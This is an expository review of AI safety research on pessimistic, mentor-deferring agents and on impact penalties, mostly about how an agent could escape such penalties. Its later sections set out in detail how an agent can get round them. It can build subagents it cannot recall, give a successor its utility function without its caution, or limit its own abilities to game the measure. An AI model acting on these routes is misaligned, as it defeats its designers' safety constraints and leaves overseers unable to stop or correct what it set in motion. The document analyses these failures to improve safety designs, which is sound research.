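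An agent like this explores very little, so it needs a mentor. At each step it randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, in proportion to its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case value is 0.

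The main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened. An event is a set of histories that each end in an action, such as those in which the agent has just started a fire. Cohen and Hutter take the true model of the world and imagine a copy that agrees with it until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the agent's set of models, any policy that is about to cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will therefore do something else, or defer if everything else is also worth 0, without anyone having to define E or tell the agent that it is bad.

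The chance that the agent ever causes E first, without the mentor, is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability it gave the copy at the start. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, since the bound is 50, while a β of 0.99999 lowers the bound to 1 per cent. Complicated events need a higher β, although a long opening period under the mentor's control would help by raising the weight of the true model. According to the forum post that presents Cohen and Hutter's design, it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. The agent also needs far more computation than any real machine has, and the true environment must be among its models.

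### Is a new successor an unprecedented event?

Building a successor counts as an event in this sense if some program, running within the time and memory limits that define the agent's models, can tell from the history so far that the agent's latest action has completed a successor. The agent's models then include one that predicts zero reward after any successor is built, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to build one, even a careful one.

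If the mentor has already built a successor and rewards continued afterwards, the evidence has refuted the model that predicted zero reward, and the theorem no longer protects against that event. It still covers narrower events, such as building a second successor or building the first one that is not pessimistic. Each narrower event has its own copy of the true model, whose starting probability may be much smaller. If the mentor's successors were all careful, a careless one is unprecedented only if a fairly simple program can tell careful successors from careless ones. This raises the recognition problem described at the start.

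The theorem stops the agent from taking an action that immediately causes E, but delayed effects are harder to rule out. According to the forum post, "taking an action that will probably lead to E" is itself an event that happens immediately, but it may be too complex for the theorem to cover. So the robot might refuse to start a fire but still build a helper that starts one later.

Cohen and Hutter's partial answer is that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event in the permitted complexity class is of no use to the agent, so it has no motive to build a helper *in order to* start a fire. But it may still build a helper that starts one as a side effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything from the fiftieth step onward makes up only about 8 per cent of total value. Suppose a helper raises the robot's reward by 10 per cent until it causes a fire at that step. Even under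 the model that predicts zero reward after a fire, building the helper is worth about 1.10 × 0.92 = 1.01 times as much as not building it. Once the fire is about to break out and the robot can't prevent it, every action has a worst-case value of 0, and the robot defers to its mentor. The theorem still holds because the mentor chose the last action, but the helper is already running by then.

### Newer pessimists

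*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler descendant of this agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new can gain the agent little and could lose it a great deal. If at some point the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever after, its expected value at that point is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A separate rule hands control to a mentor whenever the best expected value the agent can find falls to −1 or below. With L at 199, a probability of 1 per cent is enough to trigger this rule. The agent also follows mentors at random times to explore, with a probability that falls from about 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

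Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy never triggers a simple event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. Their result also covers repeated events, so it can be used to calculate how quickly precedent reduces caution. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of an event only if n × log²(n + 1) exceeds a threshold that grows with L and shrinks with the event's complexity. If that threshold is 100, with logarithms to base 2, the first nine occurrences have to come from mentors. One successor built by a mentor would therefore not free the agent to build its own, but ten might.

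They nevertheless list successors as an unsolved problem. The agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes over the original may be powerless to stop the new one. This seems to be because the rule that hands over control is not part of the agent's beliefs, whereas the pessimism about −L is, so by default the agent would want a successor to share only the pessimism. The agent plans as if it will never yield to a mentor, so nothing in its plans gives it a reason to copy the rule, much like the habit outside the utility function in the previous section. The theorem would stop the agent from building the first successor without handcuffs, but only if L is large enough and a short program can recognise such a successor.

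Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is also uncomputable, so any working version must rely on learned predictions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that an approximate agent would still yield whenever the exact agent would if it adds a margin of (L + 1) × b to the threshold, where b bounds the prediction error for every policy under comparison. With L at 199 and b at 0.005, the margin is 1, so the agent should yield at an estimated value of 0 instead of −1. A more pessimistic agent needs a wider margin for the same error. The bound may also be useless in practice, because dangerous situations are rare in training and the predictor may be inaccurate for the policies that lead to them.

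Other recent work also gives up some autonomy for safety. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) keeps an agent close to a model of a trusted demonstrator, and argues that this model should be pessimistic, sometimes declining to choose and asking for help. The pessimistic model follows the rule "Don't do anything I might never do", whereas an ordinary imitator rules out only what it knows the demonstrator would never do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can achieve high reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent, without the Bayesian calculation over a finite list of hypotheses that an earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy needed. These guarantees cover an agent only while it follows the procedure, and would cover a successor only if it did the same.

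### How worst-case reasoning can vote itself out

An agent that plans for the worst case may want a successor that does not, even when it understands the successor perfectly. In a constructed example, an agent will see signal a or b, each with probability one half, and then either wait, for a payoff of 0, or act. It takes two models of the world seriously. Under model 1, acting yields −10 after a and +12 after b. Under model 2, the two payoffs are swapped.

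Suppose it sees a. The signal was equally likely under both models, so it rules out neither. The worst case for acting is −10, and the agent waits. If it sees b, it waits for the same reason. But before the signal arrives, the agent can rank whole policies:

| Policy chosen in advance | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always act | ½(−10) + ½(12) = 1 | ½(12) + ½(−10) = 1 | 1 |
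| Act only after a | −5 | 6 | −5 |
| Act only after b | 6 | −5 | −5 |

"Always act" is best, because each model's bad case is offset by its own good case. But the agent knows that it will wait once it has seen the signal, so it would give up anything less than 1 to build a successor that always acts. It would give up as much to avoid seeing the signal, since without the signal it would act and expect 1. Free information therefore has negative value for this agent, which is one way for Neth's doubt to come true.

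Whether caution has been lost depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to do well under both models, the successor is an improvement. If they wanted the agent never to take a serious risk of −10, the successor is worse, because it gets −10 half the time whichever model is true.

Cohen and Hutter's agent recomputes its best worst-case policy at every step, so a situation like this one could give it the same motive to bind its future self. If it had never built such a successor before, the theorem on unprecedented events might still rule out building one.

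### Keeping to an earlier plan

Economists call this problem dynamic inconsistency and have studied it in people who face uncertainty without definite probabilities. The usual rules for updating a set of models do not remove it here. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes one standard rule that keeps and updates every model, and another that keeps only the models that gave the observation the highest probability. Kovach proposes an intermediate rule that keeps the models that pass a threshold. In the example, both models gave the signal the same probability, so all three rules keep both models and the agent waits.

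The most direct solution is for the agent to commit to "always act" at the start and carry it out whatever it sees. To do this, the agent has to foresee every situation that matters, and it stays bound by the models it had at the beginning.

Infra-Bayesianism gets the same result with a different update rule. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* attributes the theory to Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel and describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for agents whose models may not include the true environment. Cohen and Hutter's proofs require that the true environment be among the agent's models. The infra-Bayesian update rule is equivalent to one that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1993. When the agent sees a signal, it keeps two numbers for each model: the probability the model gave to that signal, and the value the agent's policy would have earned in the cases that did not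 happen.

Suppose the agent's policy is to act after b, and it sees a. Both models assigned a probability of ½ to seeing a. The branch where the agent would have seen b adds ½ × 12 = 6 to its expected value under model 1 and subtracts ½ × 10 = 5 under model 2. Acting now is worth ½(−10) + 6 = 1 under model 1 and ½(12) − 5 = 1 under model 2, so its worst case is 1. Waiting is worth 6 under model 1 and −5 under model 2, so its worst case is −5. The agent therefore acts, as it planned to, and has no reason to want a successor with a different rule.

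The disadvantage is that the agent's choice after signal a depends on what would have happened after signal b. Anyone who sees only signal a will see the agent risk −10 for the sake of a branch that can no longer occur. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, offer a rule that considers only what can still happen and keeps preferences constant over time, but their agents may care *when* they learn something. Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, weaken the consistency requirement instead. An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps judging from its initial standpoint, which is a drawback if its reasoning later improves.

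Ebtekar and Cohen's approach avoids the difficulty for most of what the agent does, because it puts the pessimism into a single prior and then maximises expected value using ordinary Bayesian updating, which is consistent. The exception is the rule that hands control to the mentor, which is not part of that updating.

Consistency does not determine how cautious the stable agent will be. In the example, the good outcome is worth +12, so the agent plans to act and then does. If the good outcome were worth +8, "always act" would be worth −1 in advance, so the agent would plan to wait and then do so. Designers who want it to wait in both cases must build that caution into its values. For example, if they counted the bad outcome as −20 instead of −10, "always act" would be worth −4 even with the good outcome at +12, and the agent would have no reason to want a successor that took the risk.

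## How a subagent escapes an impact penalty

Designers who put caution into an agent's values have to specify what it should avoid, and they cannot foresee every side effect that matters. An impact penalty requires less foresight because it applies to large changes of any kind. It gives the agent a reason to leave a vase alone even if nobody mentioned vases. But if the penalty depends only on what one particular agent could do, that agent may be able to build a second agent that the penalty does not cover.

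### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation. The paper assumes that designers will often get a reward function wrong and correct it after seeing mistakes, which is too late if a factory robot has already wrecked expensive equipment. Damage like this tends to affect many goals at once, since a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore often keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

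The designers give the agent a primary reward R for its task and a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ. The agent doesn't try to collect the auxiliary rewards, which serve only as gauges. For each one, Q_Rᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent would expect if it took action a in situation s and then did whatever was best for Rᵢ. This is the attainable utility of Rᵢ. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The penalty adds up how far an action moves each attainable utility from where doing nothing would have left it:

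PENALTY(s, a) = |Q_R₁(s, a) − Q_R₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_Rₙ(s, a) − Q_Rₙ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises this reward, with later steps discounted as usual:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is normally the sum of the values Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. The parameter λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kitchen robot can push through a shelf of glassware for a task reward of 0.5 or walk round it for 0.3. It has two auxiliary rewards, one for reaching the pantry and one for stacking glasses. After doing nothing, it could collect 0.8 of the first and 0.6 of the second. After pushing through the shelf, it could collect only 0.5 and 0, because shards block the way and no glasses remain. The penalty is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, which is divided by a scale of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. With λ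 at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, pushing through scores 0.5 − 0.67 × 0.9/1.4 = 0.07. If walking round lowers each attainable utility by 0.02, it scores 0.28, so the robot walks round.

This formula penalizes gains as well as losses, even gains nobody minds, such as the robot getting better at stacking glasses. Turner and colleagues include gains because the agent might try to avoid shutdown. If people are about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal. Hiding from them would raise its attainable utilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty.

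They tested the penalty in five small gridworlds, where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. With auxiliary rewards drawn at random, the version that planned ahead got the best outcome in all five. It did not wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its off-switch, although nobody had specified these as side effects.

### What the agent compares itself with

An impact penalty measures change from a baseline state. The formula above uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which at each step is the state that would result if the agent did nothing for that one step. The plain inaction baseline is the state that would now exist if the agent had never acted.

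Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference between the inaction and stepwise baselines with a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the inaction baseline counts the intact vase as impact on every later step. The robot therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue once, then compares the robot's later actions with a world in which the vase is already safe.

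The stepwise baseline also ensures that an agent that does nothing receives no penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) acknowledges a disadvantage of this, which is that the agent isn't penalized for side effects that would also occur if it did nothing. For example, a self-driving car approaching a bend would leave the road if its driver did nothing, so the agent driving it isn't penalized for leaving the road. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but it is hard to define a baseline like that for every task.

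### Eight steps from the red button

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures*, a 2020 sequence of forum posts, showed how an agent could get round both baselines by building a subagent. The main example, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, is a grid with a robot, a blue button and a red button. The robot, A, moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three of the objects on the grid are parts that fit together into a second robot. A gets a task reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The only auxiliary reward is also 1, given the first time any robot steps on the red button. The red button represents a dangerous power that the designers don't want A to acquire.

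A starts 8 steps from the red button, so its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is γ⁸, or about 0.66 if the discount factor γ is 0.95. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison value stays at γ⁸ because nothing in this world moves unless A acts. For this baseline, Armstrong first considers a penalty on gains alone. A is then penalized only when it can reach the red button in fewer than 8 steps, since that raises its attainable utility above 0.66. If A were one step away, its attainable utility would be 0.95 and the penalty for that turn would be 0.29. If the designers multiply the penalty by a large enough weight, A avoids every square fewer than 8 steps from the button.

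The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. A can avoid the penalty by taking a long corridor, but that takes 28 turns, which makes the blue button worth 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24. A subagent could go straight there in 9 turns, which would make the button worth about 0.63. If A needs 5 turns to build the subagent, the plan takes 14 turns and is worth about 0.49, about twice as much as taking the long corridor. Building the subagent is the better plan as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

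The penalty misses the subagent because it measures only what A could do. When the subagent passes the red button, it is one step away, so its own attainable utility would be 0.95. But the formula contains only A's attainable utility, the reward A would collect if it set off for the red button at that moment. A is still at the start, 8 steps away, so the penalty is 0. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of impact penalties, calls measures like this one "indexical", meaning that they refer to a particular agent's ability to attain things. An indexical penalty has the same gap as the veto on the agent's own acts in the earlier example.

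A may even have to build the subagent to avoid the penalty. In the original map, a one-way door beside the blue button stops a robot that has come by the long corridor from turning back towards the red button. Without that door, the last stretch of the long corridor brings A within 8 steps of the red button, and A is penalised for walking there. A incurs no penalty if it stays at the start while a subagent walks instead. Building the subagent could then be A's best plan even if doing so incurred a small penalty.

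The subagent still has to avoid pressing the red button. Suppose the button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that the subagent would step on it by going that way. A could then collect the auxiliary reward by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached the button, and A would be penalised. With a heavily weighted penalty, A would send the subagent the long way round. Avoiding the button is a weaker restriction than the one on A itself, which must not even become *able* to press it more quickly.

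In a variant of this example, the red button gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can cross the button without A being penalized, by pausing on it for one extra turn so that it gives no reward. A can't do the same without a penalty, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would leave the button at the right moment to collect the reward. Its penalty therefore rises as it approaches the button, whatever it intends to do. The subagent's rule is a poor substitute for the penalty if designers want to limit the agent's power, because it allows any amount of power that goes unused.

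### Standing still

Under the stepwise baseline, even this restriction can disappear. If a is ∅ in the penalty formula, every term becomes Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅), which is 0. Once the subagent is running, A can do nothing forever and incur no penalty, whatever the subagent does. The subagent would act the same way whether or not A acted further, so its actions are part of the baseline. The penalty can therefore apply only while A is building the subagent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* acknowledged this weakness.

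Armstrong describes a way for A to build a subagent without incurring a penalty. A assembles the subagent without its legs, then installs a program that makes it stand idle for two turns after activation and afterwards do whatever A would like, without restriction. A attaches the legs last. At every stage, A's fastest way to the red button is to walk there itself, and the subagent can neither help nor hinder A during the two idle turns. Building the subagent therefore never changes A's attainable utility.

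The sequence's *Appendix*, on how a subagent could get powerful, describes a long corridor with alcoves every three squares. Each alcove contains a square that permanently gives a robot the ability to teleport. Only a teleporting robot can reach the red button, where the auxiliary reward is a large number Ω. The penalty for moving from two steps away from a teleporter to one step away is Ω(γ² − γ³). With Ω at 100 and γ at 0.95, that is about 4.5, far more than the task's reward of 1. So A zigzags down the corridor, always staying two steps from the nearest teleporter, and the penalty seems to work.

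But A can build a subagent in the square beside it without moving closer to a teleporter. A then stands still while the subagent walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. This is worthwhile whenever building the subagent saves A more than the roughly three turns the subagent needs. The subagent now has the power to teleport, which the penalty was meant to stop a robot from gaining.

One way to try to detect the subagent is to look further ahead. Turner and colleagues had already found that a one-step comparison gives too small a penalty for delayed effects. Suppose an agent has to disable its off-switch within two steps to avoid shutdown, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step brings a penalty of only 1, because after doing nothing the agent could still disable it at the second. With γ at 0.95, a comparison with actual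 shutdown would give a penalty of 20. They address this with a rollout, which simulates several more steps of doing nothing in both imagined futures before comparing them.

Rollouts do constrain the subagent. A does nothing both in reality and in the rollout, so the subagent cannot behave well in the imagined future and badly in the real one. Once A activates the subagent, the stepwise baseline therefore works like the inaction baseline, and the subagent must again stay off the red button. If the rollouts used some other policy for A, the subagent could protect A's ability to press the red button while A follows that policy, and do anything once A deviates from it. Armstrong credits a reader with finding a mistake in his first version of this argument, so the details of the rollout matter.

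### The general argument

The escape does not depend on the layout of the grid. Suppose A can build a subagent with a single action b. A designs it to dismantle itself, without any loss to A, if A starts to pursue one of the auxiliary rewards on the next turn. Otherwise the subagent pursues A's task. By definition, Q_Rᵢ(s, b) is what A would collect if, after b, it did whatever was best for Rᵢ. The subagent would then dismantle itself, leaving A where it would have been after doing nothing. So Q_Rᵢ(s, b) = Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅) for every auxiliary reward, and the penalty for b is 0. But A never actually pursues an auxiliary reward, so the subagent never dismantles itself.

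Self-destruction is the simplest way to make the two values equal, but any subagent works if it would help or hinder A just enough to keep A's attainable utility at the baseline. This gets around penalties that count both losses and gains. Armstrong compares it to carrying little cash but having a bank card, so that one could always withdraw more.

The argument assumes that the subagent can tell what A is pursuing. Armstrong thinks A could arrange this, since the two are collaborating and A could let the subagent read its mind. The argument also assumes that A can build the subagent without any intermediate step changing A's attainable utilities. This is harder to guarantee, because building uses resources and a badly placed subagent could block A's path. With a large set of auxiliary rewards, A would also have to balance many quantities at once.

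Armstrong concedes that these are a lot of constraints, but he argues that he, a human, managed to satisfy them in a few cases in a toy world, and that a powerful agent would have far more actions to choose from. The penalty also doesn't have to be exactly zero. Almost anything useful that A does will incur some penalty, so creating the subagent only has to incur less than A's other plans. This is plausible but doesn't prove that a low-penalty subagent exists in every environment. For a real machine, the plan seems most likely to fail during the construction phase.

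Flo, who summarised the *Appendix* for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that a subagent with such commitments would be dangerous. It would have to keep A's attainable utilities steady, so weakening A, for example, should trigger a large penalty unless the subagent could reverse it. Armstrong replied that the subagent makes no special commitment. It can have exactly the same goal as A, including the penalty, but the penalty still refers to A. The subagent therefore tries to complete the task while keeping *A's* measured power steady, and nothing in its goal limits its own power. This means an agent can give a subagent an exact copy of its utility function without passing on its caution.

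### Why the agent has to let go

This escape works only if A gives up some control over the subagent. If the subagent obeyed spoken orders, A could shout "go south!" when it reached the square above the red button and have the button pressed in one turn. A's attainable utility would then be 0.95 instead of 0.66, and the penalty would apply as if A were standing there. An obedient subagent would therefore have to take the long corridor too.

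An agent A under an impact penalty has a reason to build a subagent that ignores the penalty. A also has a reason to write the subagent's program early and make it hard to change, because an almost finished robot that A could still reprogram might count as additional power. Naiff and Goel note that A escapes the penalty only if it does not control the subagent once the subagent begins to act, but they consider the remaining conditions loose enough that the penalty does not really restrain A.

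In one respect, this is worse for the people in charge than having no penalty. The penalty gives A a particular reason, which it would otherwise lack, to build a helper that ignores instructions, because the helpers that score best are those A can't call back. *The subagent problem is really hard* points out that switching off the original AI achieves little once its subagents are carrying out the task, and here an order from the original AI would not stop them either.

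### Subagents and boulders

The obvious response is to also include the subagent's attainable utility in the penalty, since a subagent one square north of the red button is one step from pressing it, and A might have programmed it to do so. But the formula would then have to define what a subagent is and what it can do.

Armstrong objects that a subagent's attainable utility is meaningful only if the subagent has a set of policies to choose from, and A doesn't have to build one that does. Suppose A could achieve something either by building a robot that walks in a straight line or by pushing a boulder so that it rolls in a straight line. If the boulder rolls past the red button, it makes no sense to work out what would happen if it decided to turn south, because its momentum fixes its path. The robot's program fixes its path in the same way, and the laws of physics govern both.

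Designers might still choose a definition of "subagent", such as any machine with a processor or any machine that A assembled with its own arms. *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that an imperfect definition just gives the AI a reason to create a subagent that falls outside it. Limits on the space or resources an AI may use also give it a reason to create a subagent, because the subagent need not observe them.

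Naiff and Goel point out that the subagent could be a human whom the agent persuades to do its bidding, rather than a machine it builds. A reader of Armstrong's post made a related point using the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on many things, including the boy's age, and the reader expected a robust impact measure to need some of that complexity. Turner disagreed and called responsibility a red herring. He thought a simple measure of the agent's power could work if it was the right one.

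### Escaping without a subagent

Armstrong's general diagnosis applies even without a subagent. The formula measures what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower the penalty by limiting its own abilities. In the first gridworld, A could fit itself with a lock that stops it from turning while it walks. It could then take the short corridor to the blue button without incurring any penalty, because a robot that cannot turn cannot reach the red button, however close it passes. If fitting the lock took one time step and the walk took nine, the plan would be worth about 0.60, more than building the subagent.

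This simple lock works only if the penalty counts gains and ignores losses. Turner and colleagues' formula would also penalize A for the loss, since its attainable utility would fall from 0.66 to 0. To avoid that, A would need a restriction that released it if it ever headed for the red button but delayed it just enough to keep its attainable utility at the baseline. A would then be applying the subagent's conditional rule to its own body.

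Armstrong's extreme example is what he calls the ultimate subagent, a machine with A sealed inside it. The machine is committed to obeying A's orders in certain circumstances that will never arise, and A never speaks. As the penalty measures it, A has kept its old powers and gained none, so its penalty stays low. The machine is in effect A with fewer restrictions, and it can become very powerful.

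In these examples, self-modification undermines caution in a way that the theorem on goal preservation does not rule out. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has no reason to delete the penalty from its utility function, and it keeps it. But it changes its own abilities, and because the penalty is calculated from those abilities, it then measures something that no longer matters. An inspector who compared the agent's utility function before and after the change would find no difference.

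### The agent's enlarged set of actions

In a comment on the *Appendix*, Turner accepted the argument but pointed out that Armstrong had implicitly enlarged the agent's set of actions. The listed actions are walking, handling nearby objects and doing nothing. The escape also requires A to issue requests to the subagent and to program it with rules that depend on earlier events, such as waiting for two turns. Turner called the enlargement valid but wanted it stated openly. Armstrong agreed and replied that A's ability to manipulate anything in the eight squares around it already included these actions.

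An agent that can only walk about and push crates cannot build or program anything, so Armstrong's example doesn't show that the penalty fails for such an agent. Turner and colleagues' good results came from agents with five moves, so they are no evidence that the penalty would work for an agent that can write software. Agents become able to use the loophole as their abilities grow, and designers most want a working penalty for these more capable agents.

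Turner thought this was the main open problem in impact measurement but expected it to be solvable. He compared it to an easier form of wireheading (an agent interfering with its own reward signal), where the cause is a design choice and not the difficulty of specifying what people value. He thought a formula should be able to capture an agent's own power, and that this one had captured it badly.

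## Which impact penalties still bind when there are subagents

In Armstrong's grid, the robot avoided a penalty for getting closer to the red button by sending a helper instead. A helper is much less useful for avoiding a penalty for losing abilities. If the robot gives up its own ability to reach the button, a helper that ignores its orders does not restore that ability, so the penalty still applies. Armstrong generalized this difference into a result about which penalties still restrain an agent that has a subagent.

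### What the pair can do

The result concerns the inaction baseline, which compares the present with a world where the agent, A, never acted. For each auxiliary reward, Armstrong takes the most that A could now collect and subtracts the most it could have collected in that other world. He calls the difference A's excess power, x_A. If there is a subagent, its program determines how it responds to anything A does, so x_A already includes any help or hindrance A could expect from it. The excess power of the pair, x_pair, is calculated the same way, except that A and the subagent both do whatever is best for the auxiliary reward.

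The two robots could always do what they would have done anyway, so x_pair is at least as large as x_A. A penalty for losing power, max(0, −x), never increases as x grows, so if A keeps its own penalty low, the pair's is at least as low. This holds even though nobody has defined "subagent". A penalty for gaining power, max(0, x), can increase as x grows, so A's penalty can be 0 while the pair's would be large.

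In the grid, when the helper is one step from the red button and A is still at its starting point, A's excess power is 0 but the pair's is 0.29. If A then moves away until it is 12 steps from the button, its excess power falls to 0.54 − 0.66 = −0.12, while the pair's stays at 0.29. A penalty on losses is therefore, if anything, too strict, because it penalizes A for losing power when the pair has lost none.

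Attainable utility preservation uses the absolute value |x|, which is the sum of these two penalties. The half that penalizes losses carries over to the pair. The half that penalizes gains does not, because the pair can become able to collect far more of an auxiliary reward, but it still limits how much they actually collect. The two robots cannot collect more of an auxiliary reward than they would if A were trying its best to collect it. So if A keeps x_A near 0, the pair cannot collect much more of any auxiliary reward than A could have collected in the baseline world. Armstrong remarks that restraining gains in power and allowing losses would have better served the purpose of a low-impact design.

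He illustrates the restriction on losses with a subagent that has no legs of its own. A starts 15 steps from the red button, so its attainable utility is 0.46. If A gives its legs to a subagent that ignores orders, its attainable utility falls to 0 and the penalty is 0.46. A can avoid this by making the subagent obedient, since ordering a robot onto the button is a way of pressing it. But if an obedient subagent comes too close to the button, A gains power, and the other half of the penalty applies. If A had started 8 steps away, the subagent would have to obey an order to press the button but always take exactly 8 turns to do it.

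Armstrong describes a construction that could work for many auxiliary rewards at once. With A's cooperation, the subagent cripples A until A can only do nothing or ask for more of a particular auxiliary reward. The subagent commits to raising that reward to its baseline value if A asks, and to keeping it from going any higher if A says nothing. A never asks, but because it could, its attainable utility matches the baseline, and the penalty is 0 however powerful the subagent becomes. For this to work, the subagent must first become powerful enough to control every auxiliary reward without incurring a large penalty on the way. Armstrong thinks it probably could, unless the designers had chosen auxiliary rewards that respond to any expansion at all.

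### Three measures compared

Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a measure of that kind in 2017, called twenty billion questions. The designers choose a very long list of quantities in the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, to use Naiff and Goel's examples. The agent predicts how much its actions would change each one from the baseline, and the penalty could be the expected size of the largest difference.

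This measure is not indexical, because it doesn't refer to what any particular agent could do. A could build a subagent inside a sealed laboratory without a penalty, since the outside world would not have changed. But it would have no reason to do so, because if the subagent disturbed the stock exchange, the penalty would be the same as if A had done it. Armstrong allows one exception, a subagent sent so far away that its actions affect nothing on the list. A would have the same reason to go there itself, so the exception arises because the list is incomplete.

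Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper on stepwise relative reachability by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability R(x; y) is γᴺ, or the average of γᴺ if the outcome is uncertain. The penalty for being in state s rather than the baseline state b is the average of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0) over all states y. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

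Naiff and Goel show that relative reachability has the same general form as attainable utility, with one auxiliary reward for each state and only losses counted. It is indexical, since it depends on what A could reach, but the excess-power result implies that the penalty still binds A and its subagent as a pair. Krakovna had suggested that the choice of baseline caused the problem, and expected both penalties to be safe under the inaction baseline. She was right about relative reachability, but for attainable utility her expectation holds only for losses of power.

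| Measure | Can A build a subagent without a penalty? | Does this weaken the penalty under the inaction baseline? | And under the stepwise baseline, without rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes, unless the states describe the agents themselves | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Probably, with care | Mostly | Yes |

The good result for relative reachability has a limit because, as Naiff and Goel point out, a powerful enough agent can do a great deal of damage and still be able to reach other states. If the kitchen robot's helper could rebuild any vase perfectly, the robot could smash the vases and still reach every state with intact vases. The owner might not find that acceptable. Naiff and Goel think an agent's power also weakens twenty billion questions, but less, because that measure counts the smashed vases whether or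 not anyone could rebuild them.

One difficulty with twenty billion questions is choosing the list. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that works out that its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The list also has to leave out chaotic effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that an agent that predicts consequences in fine detail will find that everything it does changes the weather. A heavy penalty would stop it from acting at all, while a light one might allow real damage along with the harmless changes.

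Designers might try to get the benefits of both approaches by giving attainable utility a very rich set of auxiliary rewards. Armstrong expected this to behave like twenty billion questions and probably to leave the agent unable to do anything. Turner disagreed in a comment on the *Appendix*. He claimed that a set containing every linear function of a camera's pixels would not look like twenty billion questions, but neither he nor Armstrong worked through the case.

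### Choosing a baseline that still binds

The last column of the table comes from *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in Armstrong's sequence. A can avoid the penalty under every measure by standing still, because in a deterministic world this makes the actual state and the comparison state identical. If the world has some randomness, a penalty might remain, but it would partly reflect that randomness.

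Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, so the failure is not specific to subagents. With rollouts, A would incur a penalty for whatever its subagent went on to do. The subagent could avoid causing this penalty only if it earned none of the auxiliary rewards. She suggested adding a reward that any subagent would trigger, such as one for the world being in any state other than its state before the subagent existed.

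Armstrong objected that this would require a definition of "subagent". Krakovna answered that designers would only need to recognise the starting state, and she seems right. Her suggestion has a different weakness, which is that it needs a reward A would not earn by doing nothing, but in a world that changes on its own, the starting state soon disappears whether or not A acts. Armstrong's other objection is stronger. A would still have a reason to build a subagent if the penalty for doing so were above 0, as long as it was lower than the penalty for A's other ways of doing the task.

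Rollouts may even give A another reason to delegate. Krakovna acknowledged that A can benefit when the stepwise baseline starts to work like the inaction baseline. Suppose A is driving along a winding road. At every bend, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so steering counts as a large impact and A incurs a penalty. If a subagent steers instead, A avoids these repeated penalties.

The inaction baseline therefore deals better with subagents, but designers had moved away from it for good reasons. Under it, a robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt puts it back on the belt afterwards. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction may be dangerous from the start, for example when an agent takes over a moving car. They also note that some undoing is useful. A robot going shopping should close the front door behind it, in case the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline with rollouts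 penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

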